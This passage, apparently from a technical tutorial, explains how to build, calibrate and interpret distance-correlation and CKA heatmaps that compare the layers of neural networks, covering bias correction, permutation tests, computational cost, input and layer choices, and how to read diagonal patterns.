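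A corrected version of CKA uses the same centring on its similarity tables. Murphy and colleagues found that it scored about zero for random tables of every width and for the shuffled brain recordings. With the correct pairing, brain scans kept a small positive score, but magnetic recordings of brain activity did not.

### Nonlinear relations between wide layers

Distance correlation can detect nonlinear relations that linear CKA misses. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, show that this advantage can disappear in wide layers, even with the bias-corrected estimate. Under certain conditions,

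dCov² ≈ (1/τ) Σᵢ Σⱼ cov²(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where τ = √(E‖X − X′‖² E‖Y − Y′‖²), and cov(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the ordinary covariance between neuron i of one layer and neuron j of the other. Covariance registers only linear relations.

The argument starts from the fact that distances in a wide layer are nearly equal. Write the squared distance between two inputs as m²(1 + L), where m² is the average squared distance and L is small. The distance is then

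m√(1 + L) ≈ m(1 + L/2)

Over such a narrow range the square root is almost a straight line, so the distances follow the same pattern as their squares, which linear CKA uses. Zhu and colleagues show that squared distance correlation approaches an older statistic, the RV coefficient. Gröger and colleagues point out that the RV coefficient is identical to linear CKA on centred data.

Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated data in which each second-layer neuron outputs the square of its first-layer counterpart. All the covariances between the layers are zero. With 60 inputs and a 5% false-alarm rate, distance correlation detected the relation in 99.4% of trials with five neurons per layer, but in only 34.6% with 30. When neighbouring neurons in the first layer were correlated, the detection rate at 30 neurons was 82.4%.

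The theorem requires the neurons within each layer to be only weakly related, so that the distances become nearly equal. It also requires the number of inputs to stay fixed or grow much more slowly than the width. In one of Zhu and colleagues' cases, the square of the number of inputs must be small compared with the width. A map with 1,000 probe inputs is far from meeting that condition, since each layer would need far more than a million neurons. Activations that vary mainly along a few directions also keep the distances unequal.

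Distance correlation may still detect nonlinear relations between trained layers, but the theorem means that researchers can't assume it will. They can check how much the distances in each layer vary. If the spread is only a few per cent of the average distance, distance correlation will behave much like linear CKA.

Zhu and colleagues propose instead adding up the distance covariances of all pairs of neurons, with one neuron from each layer. This version detected the squared relation in every trial with 60 inputs. Comparing two layers of 4,096 neurons each would take almost 17 million comparisons. Rotating a layer would also change the result.

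Distance correlation can also give very low scores to strong relations between tables with few columns. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (Basile, Acevedo and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a score based on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a dataset. If two tables are related, describing them together takes fewer coordinates than describing them separately. For the horizontal and vertical coordinates of 5,000 points along a spiral, distance correlation was 0.02 and the new score was 0.98. In another test, four variables determined four others through sines and cosines, and distance correlation was 0.01 while the new score was 0.67. The distance correlations are probably squared or bias-corrected, because the paper reports 0.00 for two independent variables, where the ordinary unsquared score would be about 0.02.

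Basile and colleagues also passed images of handwritten digits through a random network of 15 layers, each with 784 neurons, and compared the images with the final layer's activations. Distance correlation was high when the network was nearly linear. When each layer replaced negative numbers with zero, distance correlation fell below 0.5, while their new score stayed above 0.75. This drop is harder to call a failure, since the network had changed the distances between the images. They acknowledge that their score is less informative about geometry because nonlinear distortion barely affects it.

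Basile and colleagues also compared image and text models, using news photographs and their captions. Distance correlation showed similarity among the image models and among the text models, but little between the two groups. The intrinsic-dimension score was substantial for every pair. Basile and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple transformations mapped representations from one kind of model to the other well enough for classification, so two layers can have a usable relation even when their heatmap cell is dim.

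### The permutation baseline

The bias depends on the number of inputs and the structure of both layers, so no single cutoff separates related layers from unrelated ones. A permutation baseline estimates what the same two layers would score if their inputs had nothing to do with each other:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one layer's activation table, so that each input in the other layer has a random partner.
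3. Compute the score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with K different shuffles.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the original, add 1, and divide by K + 1.

The result is a p-value, which is the same for dCor and dCor². If the layers are independent, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%.

Shuffling leaves the distances within each layer unchanged, so each shuffle only requires reordering the rows and columns of one distance matrix. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took them 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an ordinary graphics card.

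Four inputs have only 24 possible orderings, so we can score all of them in the example with the line and the square. Sixteen orderings give an ordinary dCor² of 0.831 and eight give 0.610. The correct pairing is one of the sixteen, so its p-value is 16/24, or 0.67. A score of 0.831 is therefore no evidence of a relation here. The bias-corrected score is 0.5 for the same sixteen orderings and −1 for the other eight, so its average over all 24 is exactly zero.

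Some tests avoid shuffling. Zhu and colleagues describe one that Székely and Rizzo published in 2013 for wide tables. It converts the bias-corrected dCor², here called R, into

T = √(v − 1) × R / √(1 − R²), with v = n(n − 3)/2

For independent layers with many weakly related neurons, T follows Student's t distribution with v − 1 degrees of freedom. Kontemeniotis and colleagues compared shuffling with another shortcut, a test based on the chi-square distribution. Both methods kept the false positive rate near the intended 5% in most tests of independence, though the chi-square test was too conservative for two combinations of distributions. With 50,000 observations of two single variables, shuffling took nearly 70 times as long as the chi-square test.

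A low p-value shows that the layers are not independent, which is a weak conclusion when both networks receive the same inputs. With 1,000 probe inputs, the t-test rejects independence at the 5% level once the bias-corrected dCor² exceeds about 0.0023. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of image and language models, and every pair was significant at the 5% level. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles.

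Two layers do not always pass the permutation test, even when their networks receive the same inputs. When Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks, linear CKA did not rise above the permutation baseline. The test may miss a relationship even when one layer is a function of the other.

A low p-value also does not show that two layers are alike in detail, because they can score well above a fully shuffled baseline merely by both grouping the photographs by class. Basile and colleagues took the last hidden layers of nine image networks and compared each with a copy of itself, shuffling the photographs only within each class. The distance correlation between a layer and its shuffled copy averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.25 to 0.62.

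The baseline also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each of a few videos, an unrestricted shuffle breaks up the groups as well as the pairing. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffle, for example to exchanges within a group.

### Testing a whole heatmap

A heatmap comparing two 33-layer networks has 1,089 cells. Even if the networks were unrelated, about 54 cells would pass a test at the 5% level on average. These false positives would tend to cluster, because neighbouring layers have similar distance matrices, and a cluster could look like a meaningful block.

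The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of cells, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.000046. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 21,779 shuffles. Gröger and colleagues use a method that needs fewer shuffles. They shuffle the inputs, apply the same new order to every layer of the second network, recompute the whole map and record only its highest score. They repeat this many times, and a cell in the real map counts as significant if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the recorded scores. The chance of any false positive in a map of unrelated networks is then at most 5%.

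With the ordinary score, the widest layers would usually produce the highest shuffled scores and so set the threshold for the whole map. Two narrow layers could then be related but score below that threshold. The bias-corrected score mostly avoids this.

Gröger and colleagues also use shuffling to rescale the scores themselves. If t is the threshold from the shuffled scores, the calibrated score is

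(s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. Suppose two wide layers score 0.96 with a threshold of 0.94, and two narrow layers score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.28. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.31, so most of the apparent difference comes from the thresholds. The method works with any score that has a known maximum, though the researchers did not test it on distance correlation. For linear CKA, it closely matched the corrected version that Murphy and colleagues recommend.

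They then re-examined the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models represent the world more alike as they become more capable, even when some process images and others text. Studies of such similarity often report the highest score among all pairs of layers. More capable models tend to be wider, which raises every score, and deeper, which raises the highest score because there are more pairs of layers to compare. In simulations with unrelated layers, the highest CKA score was larger for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

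Across the 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's capability and its highest linear CKA score with an image model fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend largely disappears, although 0.45 is still a moderate correlation. With bias-corrected CKA, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Correcting the bias in each cell was not enough, because choosing the highest cell had also inflated the trend. For a different score, which counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

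## Building the heatmap

A distance correlation heatmap needs one score for every pair of layers, one from each network. A layer's centred distance matrix depends only on that layer's activations, so we can compute it once and reuse it for a whole row or column of the map.

### The procedure

1. Choose n probe inputs and fix their order.
2. Run the first network on all of them, with training-time randomness switched off, and store the activations of each layer.
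3. Run the second network on the same inputs in the same order and store its activations.
4. For each layer, compute the distance between every two inputs and double-centre the matrix.
5. Divide each centred matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared cells.
6. For each pair of layers, multiply the two matrices cell by cell and add up the products. The sum is dCor², and its square root is dCor.
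7. Plot the scores as a grid.

In pseudocode, with * for cell-by-cell multiplication:

```
for each layer of both networks:
    X = stored activations, one row per probe input
    D = distances between all rows of X
    C = D - row means - column means + overall mean
    Z(layer) = C / sqrt(sum of C * C)

for each layer i of network 1:
    for each layer j of network 2:
        dCor2(i, j) = sum of Z(i) * Z(j)
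        dCor(i, j)  = sqrt(dCor2(i, j))

plot dCor, network 1 as rows, network 2 as columns
```

Programmers usually store the activations with a hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen layer runs. BonnerLab's tutorial *Analyzing and comparing deep neural networks* (2023) includes working code for this. Its hook saves the chosen layer's input, so a request for layer 3 returns the output of layer 2. Anyone who reuses the code without noticing this offset will label every row of the heatmap one layer too deep.

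Mistakes in the order of the inputs are more serious. BonnerLab's code shuffles the images on every pass through the dataset, which is harmless because it runs each batch through both networks before loading the next. If it ran the networks in separate passes, they would receive the images in different orders, and the heatmap would show only the permutation baseline.

### Time and memory

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 language models, including Llama-3.1-8B with 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B with 42. They ran the models on 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news pages. They scored each pair of layers by the share of each text's ten nearest neighbours that the two layers have in common, but their numbers of layers and texts are convenient for working out how much computation a distance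 correlation heatmap needs.

The map needs 32 + 42 = 74 distance matrices and has 32 × 42 = 1,344 cells. Each matrix has 2,048² entries and takes up about 17 MB when stored as 32-bit numbers. All 74 take up about 1.2 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

Computing the distances takes about 1.2 trillion multiplications, since the two models' layers are 4,096 and 3,584 neurons wide. Filling in the 1,344 cells takes fewer than 6 billion more. Running the models takes the most computation. Llama uses each of its 8 billion weights about once per token (a word or piece of a word), so a single text of 500 tokens takes about 4 trillion multiplications.

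Memory becomes a problem with more inputs, because the size of a matrix grows with the square of their number. With 50,000 inputs, each matrix takes up 10 GB and all 74 take up 740 GB. We can avoid storing them by multiplying out the centred cells:

dCov²(X, Y) = (1/n²) Σₖ Σₗ aₖₗ bₖₗ − (2/n) Σₖ āₖ b̄ₖ + ā b̄

This formula needs only the sum of the products and the row averages. A program can take a block of input pairs, compute their distances in every layer, add the results to running totals and discard the distances. The final scores are exact, but the program should keep its totals in 64-bit numbers because the three terms can nearly cancel.

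Approximate methods are faster still for very large sets of inputs. *NoPeek* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2020) trains networks to have a low distance correlation between a layer and the raw input, so that outsiders who see the activations cannot reconstruct the input. The paper cites a method for wide tables that projects the activations onto K random directions. For n inputs, its running time grows with nK log n instead of n², and its memory use grows with the larger of n and K. Each heatmap cell would need its own run, so the method suits maps with few layers and many inputs.

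### Averaging over small batches

Zhen and colleagues reduce the cost by splitting the inputs into batches of m, computing the score within each batch and averaging the results. For a comparison between a layer and the correct class labels, they average over the n/m batches:

(m/n) Σₜ dCor(xₜ, gₜ)

Here xₜ contains the activations for batch t, and gₜ contains the encoded labels. The description of the heatmaps gives no batch size, which makes the published scores hard to reproduce.

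Averaging over batches reduces random variation but not the small-sample bias. For two unrelated layers with 50 effective directions each, the earlier approximation gives an expected dCor² of about 0.09 on 2,048 inputs and about 0.76 on a batch of 64. The expected average over 32 such batches is also about 0.76.

Batching also leaves out most pairs of inputs. With 32 batches of 64, only 3% of pairs fall in the same batch. These pairs are a fair sample if the inputs are in random order. But image collections often store their files class by class, and a program that reads them in that order may put only one or two classes in each batch. The score then omits the distances between inputs from most pairs of classes.

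BonnerLab's tutorial computes covariances between neurons in batches and gets the same answer for any batch size, because each input contributes to the total separately. The distance correlation score can change with batch size, because distance covariance depends on pairs of inputs and the score also involves a division. A better shortcut is therefore to average the bias-corrected distance covariance and each layer's bias-corrected variance over the batches, and divide only once at the end.

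### Choosing inputs and layers

The table shows how differently three studies set up their comparisons.

| | Zhen and colleagues | Wolfram and Schein | Edamadaka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe inputs | ImageNet validation photographs | 2,048 web texts | 50,000 molecules or materials per dataset |
| Points compared | Many points inside each block or stage | End of each block | Last hidden layer |
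| Activations for one input | Whole output as one long list | Last token | Average over atoms, if the model has a list for each |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine | Euclidean for dCor² |

The probe inputs determine which distinctions can affect the map. If they are all photographs of cats, the distance matrices contain no information about how either network separates cats from trucks. Wolfram and Schein found that using other kinds of text could change the pattern in their maps. Using more inputs reduces both the bias and the random variation, but more photographs of cats would still leave out the distinction between cats and trucks.

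The two networks can receive inputs in different forms, as long as matching rows refer to the same thing. Edamadaka and colleagues gave some models a molecule as a string of characters and others the positions of its atoms. In one comparison, Wolfram and Schein gave one model English passages and the other German translations of them.

What counts as a layer also varies. Most language models and many image models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens or image patches, and a small fully connected network. It also contains normalisation steps, which bring the activations to a standard scale. The attention step and the fully connected network both add their results to a list of numbers that is carried from block to block.

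A heatmap of whole blocks compares these running lists. Neighbouring blocks tend to look similar because each one starts with the previous block's list. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports average ordinary correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 between neighbouring layers in two image transformers. A heatmap of attention outputs compares only what each attention step adds to the list, which can differ sharply from one block to the next.

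Zhen and colleagues included the normalisation, attention and fully connected layers of ViT, an image transformer, which gave 63 points along the axis for a network of 12 blocks. On that axis, "the first sixth of the layers" covers about two blocks. For the ResNets, an older family of image networks, they counted every convolutional layer and the final layer. Equal distances along the ViT and ResNet axes therefore correspond to different amounts of computation.

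Normalisation steps need separate labels because they rescale each input's activations by a different factor, which can change the geometry.

### Reducing each input to one row

A convolutional layer applies the same set of filters at many positions in an image, so its output is a grid of positions with one number per filter at each position. An early stage of ResNet-50, for example, has 256 filters on a grid of 56 by 56. There are three common ways to turn this output into a table:

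- **Flattening** puts all the numbers in one row, which gives 802,816 columns. Zhen and colleagues did this.
- **Pooling** averages each filter over all positions, which gives 256 columns.
- **Treating positions as inputs** gives 3,136 rows of 256 numbers for each image. BonnerLab's code does this.

Whether two images count as similar can depend on whether the activations are flattened or pooled. Suppose a filter responds at only one position, in the top left corner for one image and in the bottom right for another. The images are identical after pooling but far apart after flattening, which puts the two responses in different columns. Flattening is therefore suited to questions about where things are in an image, and pooling to questions about what it contains.

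Treating each position as a separate input works for BonnerLab's covariances, which need only a 256 by 256 table. It is impractical for a full distance matrix, because a thousand images would produce over 3 million rows and the matrix would take up about 39 TB. The two layers would also need grids of the same size for their rows to match.

Language models have one list of activations per token, and texts differ in length, so flattening doesn't work. Wolfram and Schein used the last token's activations. In the models they studied, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text.

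Using only the last token's activations may give the end of the text too much influence. For one article, Wolfram and Schein looked at the nearest neighbours shared by a layer of Llama and a layer of Gemma. Many of these texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Averaging over all tokens reduces the influence of the ending, but it also blurs differences between the parts of a text. Neither choice suits every purpose, and a pattern that appears with both is more convincing.

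### Choosing a distance

The theorems about distance correlation in the earlier sections assume Euclidean (straight-line) distance, but software often allows other distances. hyppo's *PartialDcorr*, a function for partial distance correlation, uses Euclidean distance by default and also accepts cosine and city-block distance. Székely and Rizzo extended the theory to dissimilarities, which don't have to satisfy the usual rules for distances.

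Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activation lists, so it ignores their lengths. If u and v are the two lists after scaling each to length 1, then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 u·v = 2 × cosine distance

Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between lists of activations scaled to length 1. Using it in the formula for dCor² gives the linear CKA of the scaled activations, and a score of 0 no longer guarantees independence. Using ordinary Euclidean distance between the scaled lists also ignores their original lengths, but it keeps the guarantee for the scaled activations.

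Rescaling each neuron is a separate choice. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes centring and normalising the activations before a comparison as standard practice. Centring doesn't affect distance correlation, but dividing each neuron's activations by their spread can, because a neuron that barely responds to any input then counts as much as one that responds strongly. This is reasonable if the neurons' scales are arbitrary, but it can amplify noise.

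### Drawing the map

The same scores can look very different depending on the colour scale. If all the cells lie between 0.80 and 0.90, a fixed range from 0 to 1 makes the map almost uniformly bright. Stretching the colours to fit the data makes the lowest cell as dark as a score of 0 would be on the fixed scale. A fixed range is better for comparing maps, while a stretched one is better for finding faint patterns within a single map. Wolfram and Schein stretched the scale for their comparison of English and German texts and said so in the caption. A bias-corrected map also needs a range that extends below 0, so that negative scores are visible.

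Taking the square root brightens the map. A score of 0.25 on a map of dCor² becomes 0.5 on a map of dCor.

Plotting programs differ in whether they put the first row at the top or the bottom, so pairs of layers at matching depths run downwards from left to right on some heatmaps and upwards on others.

Networks of different depths produce rectangular maps. Wolfram and Schein resized theirs to squares in order to compare and average them. This puts layers at the same relative depth on the diagonal, but it changes the slope of any other line. One of their pairs was Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, with 32. If the first few layers of the two models matched one to one, the matches would form a 45-degree line on a map with square cells. Resizing would change the line's slope from 1 to either 2.5 or 0.4, depending on which model is on which axis. Resizing can also blend neighbouring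 cells, so the original rectangular map should be available too.

### One cell per pair of networks

A heatmap can also have whole networks on both axes, with one layer representing each. Edamadaka and colleagues drew such maps for their 59 models, using each model's last hidden layer. Their distance correlation map is based on QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small organic molecules.

They also tested whether better models are more alike. On 1,000 QM9 molecules, models that predicted energy more accurately tended to have a higher dCor² with the most accurate model, a version of Orb V3. They chose distance correlation for this test because most of the models had been trained on other kinds of matter, which could make a molecule's nearest neighbours less meaningful.

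One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies well but had a low score with Orb V3. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that MACE-OFF learned a solution that works for these molecules but transfers poorly to others. They note in support that Orb V3 does much better on a more varied set.

Some of the accurate models share a design or training data with Orb V3, which could raise their scores regardless of accuracy and so explain the trend. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on materials similar to the training data, models trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same design.

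A bright cell on this kind of map does not show that the models perform well. Nearly all of them performed poorly on the large, unfamiliar molecules, where distance correlation was higher than on materials. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models share a representation that lacks important information about these molecules.

They also condensed some of their maps, which used a variant of CKA, by averaging the scores of all models of the same design. On the condensed diagonal, this average includes each model's score of 1 with itself, so if eight models all score 0.5 with one another, their cell is 0.56.

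Using only the last hidden layer ignores the earlier layers. Khandait and Gerken instead combine several layers of each network before comparing the networks. They rescale each layer's centred matrix and add a constant, so that every entry is at least zero and every row adds up to 1. Each row then works like a set of probabilities for moving from one input to another. They multiply the matrices of several layers to get one matrix per network, then compare the two networks' matrices using the squared distance correlation formula. The method can't combine many layers, because the rows of the product become more and more alike. The best choice of layers also depended on the test.

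### What the caption must state

Reproducing a heatmap requires knowing more than the name of its similarity score. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) compared implementations with the same name, taken from code published with research papers, and found that versions of CKA gave different results. The name "distance correlation" is also ambiguous, since papers use it for both dCor and dCor².

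A caption, or a methods section that it refers to, should therefore state:

- the exact version of each network
- the source and number of the probe inputs, and how the researchers selected and prepared them
- the points in each network that count as layers
- the token used, or the method of flattening or pooling
- the distance and any rescaling
- whether the score is dCor, dCor² or bias-corrected, and the batch size if there were batches
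- the colour range, the direction of the axes and any resizing

For a map of the two language models in the cost example, an invented caption might read:

> The heatmap shows the distance correlation (dCor, with the square root and no bias correction) between the layers of two base models, Llama-3.1-8B (32 rows, first block at the top) and Gemma-2-9B (42 columns, first block on the left). Activations are from the end of each block at the last token. The inputs are the first 512 tokens of each of 2,048 random OpenWebText articles, which are listed in the code repository. Distances are Euclidean, with no rescaling, and all inputs are in one batch. Colours run from 0 to 1.

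## Reading the diagonal

A bright diagonal means that layers at matching depths in two networks arrange the probe inputs more similarly than layers at different depths do. For this to happen, each network must change its arrangement of the inputs from layer to layer, and both networks must go through similar arrangements in the same order. The whole map would be equally bright if the arrangements never changed, and no cell would stand out if they changed in unrelated ways.

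### One network against itself

When one network supplies both the rows and the columns, every diagonal cell compares a layer with itself, so its score is 1 even if the network is untrained. The informative part of this map is how quickly the scores fall with distance from the diagonal.

In transformers, similarity scores often fall slowly away from the diagonal, because each block adds its output to what was already there. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, consider an idealised network in which every block adds an equally large update, unrelated to all the others. Linear CKA between layer l and a later layer m is then l/m. Layers 30 and 32 would score 0.94, and even layers 16 and 32 would score 0.50, although no two blocks add the same thing.

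Gahtan and colleagues summarise such maps with an "effective depth", which equals 1 divided by the average CKA in the map. In their models with 7 billion weights or more, it ranged from 1.15 to 2.30, so the average CKA was between 0.43 and 0.87. In fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured, the layers were more alike than in the idealised network.

### Two seeds of one design

A heatmap comparing two networks with the same design but different seeds is not guaranteed to show a diagonal, so researchers have used such pairs to test similarity scores. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they found the highest-scoring layer in another copy and checked whether it was in the same position, which a random guess would get right about one time in ten.

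| Score | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with a wide Gaussian kernel (0.8 of the median distance) | 99.3% |
| CKA with a medium Gaussian kernel (0.4) | 99.1% |
| CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel (0.2) | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the normalisation | 22.2% |
| Canonical correlation after removing minor variation | 9.9% or 15.1% |
| Canonical correlation weighted by activity | 11.1% |
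| Basic canonical correlation | 1.4% or 10.6% |

Where the table gives two figures, the first is the mean of the correlations and the second is the mean of their squares. The older scores did little better than chance, and one did much worse. The gap was much smaller for transformers with sublayers of equal width, where every score beat chance.

Kornblith and colleagues did not test distance correlation. Because dCor² is CKA with a different kernel, it would probably pass their test, but the results with a narrow Gaussian kernel show that the choice of kernel can matter.

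Later studies repeated the check. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, on average over five ResNet-18 networks, each layer's best match was the layer in the same position, both with ordinary CKA and with a version that removes similarity due to the inputs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that a newer score was slightly more accurate than CKA, with less spread around the diagonal.

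*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* also compares the distance between matching layers of two networks with distances inside one network. Under weighted canonical correlation, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same network.

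The test assumes that layers in the same position should match. If researchers choose a score because it produces a diagonal, that diagonal is no longer independent evidence that the layers correspond.

Some newer evidence also suggests that seeds can matter. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) shows pictures of layer 5 in models that differ only in their seed. The arrangements diverge early in training and stay different. The comparison is visual and each picture uses its own projection, so it doesn't show how far a similarity score would fall.

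*Logic Before Language* (2026) compares networks trained from three seeds by drawing a CKA map of each network against itself, and these self-maps correlate above 0.99. Similar self-maps don't imply that a map between two networks would have a diagonal. If we shuffled the inputs to one network, using the same order for every layer, its self-map would stay the same but the diagonal between the two networks would disappear.

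Shared starting weights make a diagonal easier to obtain. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares image models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrower dataset of bird photographs. Two fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model had an average similarity of 0.89 and a clear layer-to-layer match. Two models with different pretraining scored 0.80 and matched less clearly. The first pair differed only in fine-tuning seed, so comparing them is a weaker test than comparing two networks trained from scratch.

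### Networks with different numbers of layers

When the networks differ in depth, layer 10 of one has no obvious counterpart in the other. Wolfram and Schein studied this case in 24 language models from five developers, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They scored each pair of layers by the share of a text's ten nearest neighbours that the two layers have in common, averaged over 2,048 web texts, rather than by distance correlation. Random neighbours would give a score of about 10/2,047, or 0.005.

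One text about ice climbing illustrates the pattern. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the text's ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. The text's neighbours changed between the earlier and later layers of each model, but at each stage they were largely the same in both models.

Layers tended to be most similar to those at roughly the same relative depth in other models, such as a layer 30% of the way through one model and a layer about 30% of the way through another. The best scores were about as high for middle layers as for early and late ones. Changing the number of neighbours, even to one, shifted the scores but left the diagonal in place.

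The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B matched those of the much shallower Mistral-7B almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to few in the smaller one. The late layers were all fairly similar, which weakened the diagonal there. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs a certain number of layers, often 15 to 20, to parse its input, but that smaller models can compress the more abstract work in the middle.

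Several of the 24 models are versions of others on the list, trained further to follow instructions, so the 24 are not all independent. But the proportional pattern also appears with other methods. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fits a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, and the predictions are best between layers at the same relative depth. Using CKA on image classifiers, Kornblith and colleagues found that the extra layers of a deeper network fitted in between those of a shallower one.

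Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network to predict one language model's activations from another's. Part of the network learned how much weight to give each source layer. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, the weights mostly formed a band near the proportional line, and each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers. The band curved in the middle when the models differed in depth and was less clear for pairs that included Gemma.

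### How the inputs change the diagonal

Wolfram and Schein found diagonals with several kinds of web text, including film reviews. The diagonal was weak when one model received passages from English books and the other received German translations. Scores fell overall, but one model's middle layers were still more similar to the other model's middle layers than to its early or late ones.

When Gemma-2-9B was compared with its instruction-tuned version on web text, the diagonal was strong at every depth. On prompts designed to test instruction following, the later layers were much less alike. Tuning may have changed what those layers do, or the developers may have trained only those layers. A map made only from web text would not have shown the difference.

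The diagonal disappeared when the inputs were random strings of 100 characters. Early and late layers were similar to one another across models, whatever their relative depth, while middle layers were dissimilar. Many cells were bright because the early and late layers mostly grouped strings by one simple property, their last few characters. For example, the neighbours of a string ending in "Uc" also ended in "Uc".

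### Contrast and shape

The random strings show why the diagonal's contrast with the surrounding cells matters more than its brightness. If the diagonal averages 0.95 and the rest of the map averages 0.94, the high scores are little evidence that particular layers correspond. A diagonal averaging 0.50 in a map that otherwise averages 0.20 is much stronger evidence. Wide layers, too few inputs or the running list in a transformer can also make cells bright, even when the networks don't go through the same stages.

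The shape of the diagonal can suggest how two networks differ, but mistakes in building the map can produce the same shapes.

| Pattern | Possible meaning | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted diagonal | One network has extra layers of processing near the input | A labelling error, such as saving each layer's input instead of its output |
| Bent diagonal | One network spreads part of the processing over more layers | Unevenly spaced measurement points |
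| No diagonal, bright map | The arrangement barely changes with depth | Small-sample bias, or one property that dominates the inputs |
| No diagonal, dim map | The networks arrange the inputs differently | Inputs in a different order in each network |

When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of an image classifier eight times, the arrangement stopped changing partway through, and more than half of the layers resembled the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations also stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which supports the view that the later layers contributed little.

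A missing diagonal can help identify unrelated models. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares features derived from attention and finds that related models keep a diagonal, while unrelated ones have uniformly low CKA. The average score was 0.99 for related models and 0.16 for unrelated ones.

Sometimes one model differs from the rest of its family. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) reports unusually low CKA between the middle layers of Pythia-2.8b and those of every other tested Pythia model that had at least 1 billion weights. The paper also notes that parts of Pythia-2.8b's design depart from the family's usual scaling pattern.

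### Testing for a diagonal

To test whether a diagonal could be due to chance, Wolfram and Schein first had to define one for rectangular maps. Suppose the deeper model supplies n rows and the shallower one m columns. Their generalised diagonal contains every cell in row i and column j for which

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

For networks of equal depth, the diagonal of the heatmap is the ordinary matrix diagonal. Otherwise it is a band from corner to corner with n − m + 1 cells in each column, where n is the number of rows and m is the smaller number of columns. In the 42 by 32 map of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each column contains 11 diagonal cells, so the band covers 352 of the 1,344 cells.

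| Layers in the two networks | Cells in the map | Cells in the generalised diagonal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 1,024 | 32 | 3% |
| 42 and 32 | 1,344 | 352 | 26% |
| 80 and 32 | 2,560 | 1,568 | 61% |

The test compares the average score inside the diagonal band with the average outside it. For networks with 80 and 32 layers, the cells outside the band form two triangles that pair earlier layers of one network with later layers of the other. A higher average inside the band shows that the pairs in these triangles match less well, but it is only weak evidence of how closely the best matches follow a line.

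The average inside the band was higher for every pair of models. Wolfram and Schein first checked this with a one-sided t-test, and the largest p-value for any pair was 8 × 10⁻⁷. The t-test assumes that the cells are independent, but all the cells in a row use the same layer's activations, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar. If each 5 by 5 patch of the map counted as only one observation, the 1,344 cells would amount to about 54 observations, and the standard error would be five times as large as the one the t-test uses.

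They therefore used a block bootstrap, which keeps neighbouring cells together:

1. Cut the map into overlapping 5 by 5 blocks, with blocks at the edge wrapping round to the other side.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and assemble them into a scrambled map of the original size.
3. Calculate the difference between the averages inside and outside the band.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of scrambled maps whose difference is at least as large as the real one.

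The scrambled maps contain similar bright patches, but in random places. For most pairs of models, no scrambled map matched the real difference. The largest p-value was 4.84 × 10⁻³, and it rose to 0.0154 with 10-by-10 blocks. Wolfram and Schein claim that every pair has a diagonal, so the largest p-value applies to the whole claim, and they don't need to correct for the number of pairs.

### Applying the test to distance correlation

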